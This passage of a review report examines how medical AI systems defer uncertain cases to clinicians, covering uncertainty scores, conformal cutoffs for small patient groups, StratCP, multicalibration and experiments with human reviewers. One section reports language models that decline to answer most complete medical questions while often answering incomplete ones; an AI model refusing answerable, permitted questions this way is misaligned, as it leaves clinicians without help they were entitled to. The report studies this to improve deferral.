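On familiar images, both learned methods improved at first as they deferred more, but one began to get worse at about 15% of images deferred and the other at about 40%. Small changes in the penalty for deferring caused large changes in how often the models deferred, and each new penalty required retraining. SWAG, the Bayesian network and the plain softmax score improved as they deferred more, as they should, while Monte Carlo dropout got steadily worse.

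The two-stage learned method mostly deferred glaucoma images, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. This is less harmful than it appears from the accuracy figures, because those patients would see an expert. But the method had learned to recognize a disease instead of its own errors, so it might not defer images of a disease that was absent from training.

The researchers imitated unfamiliar data by blurring the test images or adding random noise, at five levels of severity. Blurring made little difference. With noise, the two-stage method's accuracy fell at every deferral rate, so it was deferring images it got right and keeping ones it got wrong. Confidence thresholds can misrank cases from rare groups in the same way. With the other learned method, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes made the model defer less. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as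 expected on noisy images.

The uncertainty scores would also be awkward to use. Most were close to zero, and a small change in the threshold could make a model defer everything. For the Bayesian network, useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

These results support Wundram and Baumgartner's preference for uncertainty scores, particularly SWAG, when image quality drops, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar people. No model acceptably classified real photographs from a camera not used for the training data, so the researchers did not test deferral on them. Yet a model that cannot classify images from a clinic's camera needs to defer. Both methods in the comparison also used a fixed penalty for deferral, so neither could learn which cases an expert handles well, which is the main advantage of learned deferral.

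### Abstention when the equipment changes

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, tested abstention on real images. They trained an ensemble of five networks to tell diseased from normal tissue, using a set of 6,746 images of the digestive tract. In one test, they split the images at random. In the other, they trained on the 837 images with the most common resolution and tested on the 5,909 with other resolutions, as a stand-in for a change of equipment.

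| Measure | Random division | Different resolution |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for disease | 0.994 | 0.723 |
| Diseased images recognized | 94.5% | 41.7% |
| Normal images recognized | 97.9% | 87.4% |
| Average uncertainty when right | 0.095 | 0.290 |
| Average uncertainty when wrong | 0.509 | 0.406 |

The uncertainty measure is entropy, which is 0 when the model gives one answer all the probability and 1 when it gives both answers equal probability. After the change of resolution, entropy rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones, so the gap between them, which a threshold relies on, shrank from 0.414 to 0.116.

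Abstention still improved accuracy, from 68.3% to 85.2% when the model kept only the quarter of images it was most certain about. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that the method can reliably clear patients the model confidently calls normal, but their own figures don't support this. Within that quarter, the model recognized 98.5% of normal images but only 61.1% of diseased ones. These rates imply that it called about 200 diseased images normal among the 1,477 it kept, so nearly one in five of its confident "normal" answers was wrong.

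Temperature scaling, fitted to labeled images at the new resolutions, cut the average calibration error from 17.2 to 3.6 percentage points. As in the intensive-care tests, it did not change which cases the model would defer first.

The study can't establish how much of the drop in performance was due to equipment, because images with different resolutions may also differ in anatomy, disease or image processing. The model also had over six times as many training images when the data was divided randomly.

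### Language models that can decline to answer

A language model can abstain by declining to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this when a medical question lacks essential information. They took 1,007 questions based on medical licensing exams and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. They used GPT-4.1 mini to find and remove the fact most important to answering each question. They then presented the original and altered versions with and without an option to abstain.

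The researchers tested open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters and four GPT models from 2024 and 2025, and caution that newer models may behave differently. The table shows results for five of the open models on 700 AMBOSS questions, with the option to abstain. The last column counts every question a model neither declined nor got right.

| Model | Abstained, full question | Abstained, key fact missing | Wrong, key fact missing |
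|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 3% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 2% | 8% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15% | 21% | 46% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 66% | 19% |

Removing the key fact made these models abstain only slightly more often. Qwen2.5 7B gave the fewest wrong answers, but it also declined to answer more than half of the questions that had all their facts. Larger models, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made little difference. The Qwen models abstained slightly less with their reasoning mode switched on.

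Annotators then judged 49 of the altered questions. They thought a human expert would decline to answer 38 of them, and the Qwen models had abstained on 5 of those 38. Machcha and colleagues note that the models rarely abstained without need, because only 2 of their 7 abstentions were on the other 11 questions. But the models abstained on 18% of those 11 questions and 13% of the 38, so on this small sample they were no more likely to abstain when they should have than when they shouldn't.

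The paper's more hopeful finding is that models become more uncertain when given an option to abstain, as measured by the size of their conformal prediction sets. Part of the increase occurs because the option adds one more possible answer to every set. For GPT-4o mini instructed to reason step by step, adding the option raised the average set size from 5.71 to 6.71.

A model's stated confidence may not be a better guide. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that medical models' stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are right. Tang and Chen trained a model to give a probability for each answer on a supplied list instead of writing the answer as text. This made its probabilities much more reliable in three of four kinds of task, with similar accuracy. But, as with softmax, a disease missing from the list gets no probability.

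### Prescribing for children with epilepsy in Uganda

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, tested language models on Ugandan children with epilepsy, a population that medical datasets mostly leave out. The models had to read clinic notes and propose the drugs the local doctor would prescribe. The two sets of records covered 332 and 367 patients. Neurologists reviewed the models' reasoning and traced the errors to Western prescribing habits. A model may make such an error confidently, because the same prescription might be right in another country.

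The researchers' system, MANANA, adapts a model without retraining it. One copy of the model proposes prescriptions for a batch of visits, another compares them with what the doctor prescribed, and a third turns recurring mistakes into written instructions for later batches. The system learned from 50 patients in the first set of records, and the researchers used 20 more to choose among versions of the instructions. For first visits where the doctor prescribed one drug, that drug was among the system's three suggestions about 90% of the time in the first set, up from 44% with a basic prompt. In the second set, which the system had not learned from, the figure rose from 53% to 87%.

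To decide when to defer, the system runs five versions of its instructions, saved at different stages of learning, and treats agreement on a prescription as confidence.

| Cases the system keeps | Agreement with the doctor, first set | Agreement with the doctor, second set |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

This is the most encouraging result for an under-represented group among these studies, because the confidence score still worked on records from different clinicians. The result depended on knowing which population was missing and having doctors' decisions for 70 local patients. The system did far worse when children needed several drugs. On first visits, its three suggestions included the right combination only 31% of the time in the first set and 40% in the second.

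Agreement with a doctor does not show that the treatment worked. Rajesh and colleagues note that local prescriptions also reflect which drugs are available and affordable, so a system that copies them may learn to treat choices forced by scarcity as good practice. They calculated the deferral results afterwards, on the test data, and say that the system is not ready to prescribe on its own. The records came from referral centers with specialists, but the system is meant to help clinics that have none, and patients at those clinics may differ.

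### What a held-out group can show

In all of these tests, researchers chose the unfamiliar cases from data they already had. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to train on some classes of an existing dataset and treat the rest as unseen. The held-out patients had still reached a clinic, had a usable image taken and received a diagnosis that fits an existing category. The tests therefore leave out people who are missing from the data because they can't get to a clinic or because its equipment doesn't suit their bodies.

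Researchers also use unfamiliar data to adjust detectors before the final test. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) follows benchmark rules that provide unfamiliar examples for tuning where available. Guha Roy and colleagues selected their models in a similar way, using rare conditions that were not in the final test. An operator has no such examples for a group that nobody has identified, and can't tell whether the chosen settings suit it.

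The models may have already seen some of the "unseen" cases. Some of the skin models had first trained on unlabeled images from skin cancer clinics, which may have included the rare conditions in the test. The X-ray detectors relied on models pretrained on large collections of medical images and text, which probably included some of the findings left out of the descriptions. This would make the tests too easy. Guha Roy and colleagues point to an opposite effect, since a system in real use would meet some rare conditions it had trained on.

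The researchers also set the share of unfamiliar cases. Unseen conditions made up 44% of the skin test, but an operator would not know what share of patients belong to a group missing from the training data. AUROC does not depend on that share, so a clinic can't use it to predict how many patients will be missed.

Success in detecting one held-out group is weak evidence of success with another. CLASP separated children's X-rays from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.999, but its AUROC on unseen findings was only 0.664. A hospital that had tested it only on children would have had good reason to trust it, but would then have missed many of the patients with a disease the model had no description for.

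## Tests of methods meant to protect small groups

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs work without a list of the groups to protect. Designers who have such a list can calibrate the model separately for each group. In tests, separate calibration usually worked for groups with enough calibration cases, although it widened the prediction ranges or sent many more cases to humans. For the smallest groups, it sometimes made errors more common.

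### Separate cutoffs in Alzheimer's forecasts

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* tested separate cutoffs on two Alzheimer's datasets, ADNI (400 people) and OASIS-3 (658 people). Two models used data from a person's first visit to forecast brain and cognitive measurements one, two and four years later, and a conformal method put a range around each forecast. A prediction counted as right only if every measurement fell within its range. Before looking at the results, the researchers named the highest-risk group for each of eight characteristics. One was people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

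The table gives set coverage for some ADNI groups, using one of the models and a 90% target. The last column gives coverage with the researchers' own fix.

| Group | Visits tested | One cutoff for everyone | Separate cutoffs | Repaired cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Non-White | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
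| Dementia rating above 4 | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

With one cutoff for everyone, the ranges failed most often for people with more severe dementia. Across both collections and both models, groups at high clinical risk fell 6.1 percentage points short of the target on average, while groups defined by age, sex, education or race met it on average. Within those demographic groups, however, people aged 80 or over fell about 5 points short, and people with 12 years of education or less fell up to 9 points short.

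Separate cutoffs helped the oldest people but sharply reduced coverage for people with two copies of APOE4 and also reduced it for non-White participants, whom the shared cutoff had protected well. According to the paper's abstract, shared cutoffs fell short in 57 of 68 combinations (84%) of group, model and target, but the figures in the results section are 44% for shared cutoffs and 71% for separate ones. The 57 probably counts combinations in which either method failed.

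Separate cutoffs failed because the groups were small. Each round of testing had about 73 people for calibration, and dividing them by group and length of follow-up left very few in the rarer groups. When a group has too few cases for its target, the standard procedure gives an infinitely wide range. The researchers considered such a range useless to a doctor, so they used the group's highest score as the cutoff instead. A new patient in a group with *n* calibration cases then has an *n*/(*n* + 1) chance of falling within the range, or 80% if the group has four cases.

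Replacing infinite ranges removed the protection they give in a deferral system, because the substitute ranges could be very narrow. In OASIS-3, the ranges for people with a dementia rating above 4 were a fifth as wide as those from a shared cutoff and contained the true values only 77% of the time. A system that defers when a range is wide would not have deferred these patients.

### The width of repaired ranges

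The repair has three steps.

1. Give each group its own cutoff, so that groups with unusually large forecast errors get wider ranges.
2. Pool the calibration cases from ten rounds of training, scoring each person with a model that did not train on her. This raised the typical number of visits behind each cutoff from about 17 to about 78.
3. Never let a group's cutoff fall below the shared one.

With these steps, coverage in 91% of the high-risk groups was no more than a point below the target, and their ranges were typically 1.2 times as wide as with a shared cutoff. For a 90% target, the proof behind the pooling guarantees overall coverage of only a little under 80%.

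The researchers compared their repair with the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, which also covers each listed group at the target rate. The table shows the results for groups at high clinical risk, with width measured against a shared cutoff.

| Forecasting model | Target | Gibbs and colleagues' method | Repaired cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JointFlow | 90% | 91.6%, 1.23 times as wide | 91.3%, 1.17 times |
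| Latent ODE | 90% | 91.5%, 2.35 times | 89.8%, 1.48 times |
| JointFlow | 95% | 95.7%, 1.68 times | 95.5%, 1.42 times |
| Latent ODE | 95% | 96.8%, 1.87 times | 95.7%, 1.44 times |

The largest reduction in width occurred in the only case where average coverage fell below its target, so some of the reduction came from covering fewer patients. For demographic groups, the two methods gave similar widths, and the repaired ranges were slightly wider in three of four comparisons.

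Pooling can't help when a group is tiny in the whole dataset. Among ADNI participants who carried APOE4 and had a dementia rating above 4, a shared cutoff with a 90% target achieved only 64% coverage. With a 95% target, coverage after the repair was still only 91%. The group had only about 12 calibration visits, and a cutoff set at the highest of 12 scores covers 92% of new cases on average.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that calibrating separately for each group requires data on every combination of attributes, such as skin color and sex, with each diagnosis. Six skin types, two sexes and ten diagnoses make 120 combinations. At an allowed error rate of 1%, each combination needs at least 99 cases, or 11,880 in all. Cases of rare diseases on seldom-photographed skin types would be the hardest to find.

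Cutoffs for groups above that minimum are still imprecise. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), the groups ranged from 32 to 355 survey respondents. With a 90% coverage target, the standard formula implies that true coverage typically varies around its average by about 5 percentage points for the smallest group and less than 2 for the largest.

### Rare outcomes in imbalanced data

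Designers can also set a separate cutoff for each outcome. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested this in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* on 15 public datasets in which one of two outcomes was less common. Their term "minority class" refers to the less common outcome, such as fraud, a malignant tumor or an early return to hospital, not to a minority of people. They used seven types of model and a 90% target, and deferred a case whenever the prediction set did not contain exactly one answer.

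| Method | Rare outcomes covered | Cases deferred |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral, low threshold for acting | 80.0% | 0% |
| One cutoff for both outcomes | 30.5% | 12.5% |
| Separate cutoff for each outcome | 92.2% | 38.3% |
| Separate cutoffs, adjusted for costs | 97.7% | 71.9% |

With a single cutoff for all outcomes, the method met its overall target by being right about the common outcome. Coverage, the share of cases whose prediction set included the true outcome, fell as the outcome became rarer. It was 4.0% for dangerous rock bursts in mines and 0.8% for truck air pressure system failures, which made up 1.7% of cases. Most of the missed cases would have had a prediction set containing only "no failure", so the system would have cleared them without review.

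An ordinary rule with no deferral did much better than the shared conformal cutoff. The researchers counted a missed case as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so the rule was to act whenever the risk exceeded 1 in 11. It caught 80% of the rare outcomes because its threshold reflected the seriousness of a miss.

Separate cutoffs require many more reviewers. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and a reviewer can handle 50, the shared cutoff needs three reviewers and the cost-adjusted version needs 15. Singh and colleagues suggest that an operator with too few reviewers could raise the allowed error rate, which would shorten the queue by letting more of the rare cases through without review.

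The paper also calculates when deferral is worthwhile. With the penalty for a review set at half that for a false alarm, the average penalty per case was 0.313 with deferral and 0.510 with the ordinary rule. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.340 for the ordinary rule, so the reduction may be much smaller. In these calculations, deferral remained worthwhile only while human reviewers erred in fewer than 18% of cases. When the penalty for a miss was 50 instead of 5, the highest review penalty at which deferral was worthwhile rose from 0.82 to 4.35 times the penalty for a false alarm.

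To set these cutoffs, an operator needs past cases of each outcome, and the cost-adjusted version also needs a figure for each kind of error. For outcomes with fewer than 50 calibration cases, Singh and colleagues suggest smoothing the scores or pooling similar outcomes. Pooling outcomes, like other forms of pooling, leaves a rare outcome without a separate guarantee.

### StratCP's error budget

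Even a coverage guarantee for each outcome doesn't limit errors among the cases a model decides alone. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) reports a screening test in which the prediction sets had 90% coverage, but about 80% of the candidates the method confidently selected were wrongly selected.

*Act or Defer* (2026), from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, presents StratCP, a method that sets one target for the patients it acts on and another for those it defers. It works with any existing model without retraining it.

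1. The operator chooses an error budget, for example that no more than 5% of the selected patients should get a wrong diagnosis on average.
2. For each possible diagnosis, the model gives every new patient a score. StratCP compares it with the scores of calibration patients whose true diagnosis is known, and computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration patients who lacked the disease but scored at least as high.
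3. StratCP selects as many patients as it can while keeping the estimated share of wrong diagnoses within the budget. Doctors can act on these predictions at once.
4. It applies the same selection rule to the calibration patients and keeps only those it would have deferred.
5. It uses the scores of these deferred calibration patients to set a conformal cutoff, and gives each new deferred patient a set of possible diagnoses.

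Suppose there are 1,000 calibration patients and 1,000 new ones. Of the new patients, 100 score 0.9 or higher, and so do 3 calibration patients who don't have the disease. Adding one to the 3 as a margin of safety gives an estimate of about 4 wrong diagnoses among the 100 new patients, which is within a 5% limit. If lowering the cutoff to 0.8 raises those counts to 150 and 9, the estimate rises to 10 in 150, or 6.7%, so StratCP does not set the cutoff that low.

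The fourth step is necessary because deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a cutoff calibrated on everyone would be too low for them. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops this kind of guarantee for selected cases. In a test on drug properties, its method met the target in every setting, but ordinary conformal prediction did not.

Zitnik Lab tested StratCP on eye images and brain tumor slides with a 5% error limit. When StratCP predicted a mutation that helps to classify brain tumors, 4.6% of its positive calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction when it acted on every prediction set containing a single answer. Both methods stayed within the limit on 39 eye conditions, but StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients and the standard method 97.5. When the task was to identify brain tumor patients who would survive at least 18 months, 95.4%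 of StratCP's selections were right, compared with 77.7% when taking the model's most probable answer for every patient.

Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* that diagnosing one common type of brain tumor from the slide alone saves about 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650. They have not yet tested StratCP in a prospective trial.

StratCP's error budget applies to each disease, not to each kind of patient. If StratCP selects 500 patients, a 5% budget permits 25 wrong diagnoses, and all 20 selected patients from a small group could be among them. A version for health records, also called *Act or Defer*, had its largest gains on rarer and higher-stakes classes, but these are also classes of outcome, such as pancreatic cancer, rather than groups of patients.

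An operator could run StratCP separately for each group that has enough calibration patients. In the basic calculation, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration patients. Letting the model act on a tenth of a group with a 5% budget therefore requires at least 199 calibration patients from that group. With only 50, StratCP selects either nobody or at least 40% of the group, so most small groups would go to a human.

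A stricter error limit for irreversible decisions raises this number. To act on a tenth of patients with no more than 1 wrong call in 1,000, StratCP needs at least 9,999 calibration patients, even if the model makes no errors on them. These must be labeled cases from the setting where the system will be used, and a small or remote clinic is unlikely to have that many.

### Abstention within many overlapping groups

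Calibrating a model separately for each group works poorly when groups overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out that it also fails when there are too many groups to list. Multicalibration instead corrects one model until its predicted risks are accurate within every group in a large collection. Among women over 80 to whom the model gives a 10% risk, for example, about 10% should have the disease. The same should hold for diabetics, women with diabetes and every other group in the collection.

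The algorithm repeatedly searches for a group whose outcomes differ from the predictions and adjusts the predictions for that group. The designers can specify a type of rule instead of naming each group. If they specify decision trees with up to three questions about a patient's record, for example, the search covers all the groups that such trees define.

*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) adds abstention after the correction. The model answers only if its predicted risk is within a small tolerance *e* of 0 or 1. Casacuberta and Kanade prove that the model answers wrongly for at most a share *e* of all people. They also prove that in every listed group it abstains hardly more often than the best error-free rule of a chosen simple type, even if a different rule is best for each group.

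The second guarantee protects groups from too much deferral, but too little deferral is usually the greater danger when a decision is irreversible. The limit on errors within a group is much weaker. This limit is *e* divided by the group's share of the population, so if *e* is 1%, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has a limit above 100%, which gives it no protection.

Making *e* smaller fixes this in principle, just as a lower overall error rate does in conformal prediction. An *e* of 0.1% is enough to limit errors to 10% in a group that makes up 1% of people. But the proof then requires the predictions' average error, for each group and rule, to be at most *e*²/8, or about one part in eight million, and no hospital has enough records to check that.

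Casacuberta and Kanade also show how to use the penalties for errors and delay to choose when a model should abstain, without retraining it. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and always 0.1 for abstaining, the model should abstain when the risk of disease is between 10% and 90%. If the penalty for abstaining is instead 0.3 for a sick patient, because waiting harms her more, and 0.1 for a healthy one, the model should abstain between 12.5% and 75%. It should then give a positive diagnosis when the risk is above 75%, rather than waiting until it is above 90%.

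The tests of group abstention used only artificial data, with ten overlapping groups of about 400 cases each. In one run, a single model that abstained when the risk was between 20% and 80% answered 91% to 98% of cases in each group. Its average error was between 0.10 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for conformal predictors trained separately on each group. None of the groups was rare, so the test does not show how well the method works for a group with ten members.

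*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect multicalibration to have trouble with small groups. The method relies on each group's observed outcomes, and a correction based on a handful of people can fit chance variation instead of a real pattern. Outside auditors may also struggle to find the problem, because *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that measuring a finished model's error across all the groups can take more computation than training a good model.

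### People who belong to no listed group

All of these methods give some answer for a person whom the designers did not have in mind.

| Method | What the operator must have in advance | What happens to a person in no listed group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs by group | Each person's group, and labeled cases from every group | She gets the cutoff of whichever group her record suggests |
| Separate cutoffs by outcome | Labeled cases of every outcome, and error costs if they affect deferral | The model decides unless it is undecided between outcomes |
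| StratCP | An error budget, and labeled cases from the same setting | The model acts if her score is high enough |
| Multigroup abstention | Rules that define the groups, labeled cases and a tolerance for error | The model answers if her predicted risk is near 0 or 1 |

In every row, whether her case goes to a human depends on the model's confidence. If the model gives a wrong answer with 99% confidence, all four methods will usually accept it.

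With two possible outcomes, the scores used by Singh and colleagues come from two probabilities that add up to 1. A prediction set is therefore empty only when neither probability is high enough, which means that the prediction is uncertain. Singh and colleagues suggest that an empty set signals an unusual case, but an unusual patient who gets a confident prediction has a set with one answer.

Some methods try to protect people without using a list of groups. One approach calibrates each prediction on the most similar past patients. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* found that this sometimes improved coverage for subgroups in hospital records, but often made the prediction sets much larger and the results less stable across splits of the data. The paper introduces a different method that forms groups without data on sensitive attributes such as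 race. This method still forms its groups from patients in the data, so it cannot calibrate on outcomes from a group that is absent.

The standard procedure always defers members of a group with no calibration cases, so an operator can defer everyone who fits no listed group by putting them in a category that has none. This works only if the record shows that a person fits no listed group. A form that offers only "male" and "female", or a database that fills in missing ancestry with the most common value, would put such a person in a listed group, and the procedure would then apply that group's cutoff.

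## Experiments with the people who receive deferred cases

Sending an unfamiliar patient to a human protects her only if the human decides well. Researchers usually estimate this without an experiment, by collecting answers from humans and a model separately and calculating what the two would achieve together. The calculation assumes that a person told "the model defers to you" decides as if no model existed. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, tested this assumption on hospital clinicians, and found that it did not fully hold.

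### Clinicians told that a model defers

The study used the records of 45 patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have several of them or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, respectively, so missing a cause usually means missing a treatment. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to establish the true causes.

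The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each read nine cases online, judged how likely each cause was and chose treatments. They had no AI help with the first three cases. For the other six, a model scored each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Clinicians in the second group first had to confirm they understood that a deferral did not mean the disease was absent.

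The study hid scores in an idealized way, using the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction along with a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden scores. No real confidence threshold finds a model's errors this well. The study therefore tests how people respond when a model defers on all of its errors and few of its correct predictions.

The table shows how clinicians did on the predictions chosen for hiding, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The diagnosis figures come from an earlier version of the paper and the treatment figures from a 2026 revision, in which a new calculation lowered the accuracy estimates by two or three points.

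| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Diseases missed | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Diseases diagnosed when absent | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
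| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 points when they saw the mostly wrong predictions, and hiding the predictions restored 8 of those points. But the mix of errors shifted compared with no AI, with missed diagnoses rising by 18% (from 39% to 46%) and missed treatments by 35% (from 31% to 42%). Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

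Hiding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment, about 11 more would go without it than if the hospital had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily. Overall accuracy counts the two errors equally, so it can recover while irreversible harm increases.

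The researchers suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the check on their understanding. Or they may have thought more readily of the diseases whose scores were still on the screen than of those whose scores were hidden. The second explanation applies only when a system hides some predictions about a patient and shows others. An earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), hid the model's whole prediction, and people were significantly more accurate when they were told that the model had deferred.

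Training might reduce the problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so something other than experience may explain it.

The confidence intervals are too wide to establish that diagnostic accuracy fully recovered. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change from that baseline, though not the differences between the two randomized groups. The clinicians were also answering a survey rather than treating patients.

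Most importantly, the study did not single out under-represented patients. The researchers chose the 45 cases to be representative of people hospitalized with respiratory failure, and nearly all the clinicians practiced hospital medicine. The results show that a deferral message can make clinicians miss more treatments in patients of a kind they often see, but the size of the effect may differ for a patient unlike any the clinician has treated. An operator who sets a threshold using the human error rate should therefore measure that rate among people who have been told that the model deferred.

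### Reviewers' workload and the cases they see

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reach a reviewer. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on a yes-or-no question about chest X-rays. The rarer answer was correct for 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with the rarer answer. With photographs of galaxies, making one of two classes rare in training raised its share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90% for two methods and to 67% for the third.

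The researchers then asked 226 people without special training to each sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and not smooth. They did not tell participants what share of the images were smooth or whether their answers were right. Participants correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when one in ten images was smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nine in ten were.

Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the lopsided groups, the longer a participant had repeated one answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched to the other. If deferral filled a reviewer's queue with one rare disease, the reviewer might start to reject correct diagnoses of it. Telling reviewers that the queue may be lopsided could help.

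The chest X-ray figures suggest that deferral can also make a queue more balanced. If the rarer answer applies to 3.2% of patients and the model defers 46% of them, those deferred patients make up about 15% of a queue that contains a tenth of all patients. That could help reviewers, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Pesenti and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this in airport security and breast cancer screening. The galaxy experiment can't show which effect would be stronger for doctors reviewing patients from a rare group.

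Participants' accuracy did not fall over the 150 images, but a hospital shift is much longer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) treats fatigue as a common cause of changes in human reliability. It introduces a method that learns from a reviewer's right and wrong answers over time and adjusts which cases it defers. The method improved the combined accuracy of human and model on chest X-rays and two other tasks. But those answers would include few about patients from a rare group, so the method would judge the reviewer mostly on ordinary cases.

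Abstention can make work easier for some people. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with AI advice. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers then measured how often participants changed their answers to follow the AI's advice on the last two decisions.

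| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves most expert (115 people) | 38% accepted its advice | 53% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73% | 68% |

The drop in acceptance among participants who did not rate themselves as experts was not statistically significant on its own. The self-rated experts reported about 20% less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, while the others reported no change. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI advice because weighing it took too much effort. An AI that abstains on some cases might keep such specialists engaged.

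The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting it could do no harm. A medical model that is confidently wrong about an under-represented group would give those patients' doctors bad advice, and the experiment does not show whether doctors would be more likely to follow that advice if the model abstained on other cases.

There is less evidence about the burden of the deferred cases themselves. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred than when they worked without AI (1.27 against 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 4). None of these experiments measured how long a deferred patient would wait. The wait depends heavily on the deferral policy, since the most protective cutoffs Singh and colleagues tested would need about five times as many reviewers as a single shared cutoff.

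### Showing reviewers a set of possible answers

A system can show the reviewer a conformal prediction set instead of hiding an uncertain prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set does not indicate which of its answers is most credible, so the reviewer must decide how to choose among them.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether prediction sets help people decide equally well about different groups. They recruited 600 participants, 200 for each of three tasks. Participants named a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second (20 options), named an occupation from a short biography (10 options), or identified the emotion in a voice recording (8 options).

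After 20 practice trials, each participant answered 50 questions and saw the correct answer after each one. A quarter of the participants worked without help. The others saw a prediction set and a statement of how often such sets contain the right answer. Some sets used one cutoff for everyone, while others used a separate cutoff for each group to equalize coverage.

To measure the benefit to a group, the researchers divided the odds of a right answer with prediction sets by the odds without them. The last two columns of the table show the benefit to the group that gained most divided by the benefit to the group that gained least, so 1 means that the sets helped every group equally.

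| Task and groups | Coverage gap, shared cutoff | Coverage gap, separate cutoffs | Benefit ratio, shared cutoff | Benefit ratio, separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 11.4 points | 2.6 points | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 2.7 points | 0.0 points | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | 3.9 points | 0.6 points | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalizing set coverage made people's decisions less equal. To cover a harder group as often as an easier one, a method has to put more answers in the harder group's sets, and larger sets helped participants less. For photographs, separate cutoffs increased the largest difference in average set size between age groups from 0.75 answers to 3.16. Compared with no help, the odds of a right answer then rose 37% for photographs of younger people and fell 9% for photographs of older people. The fall was not statistically significant, and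 several other group results were uncertain, but the pattern was the same in all three tasks.

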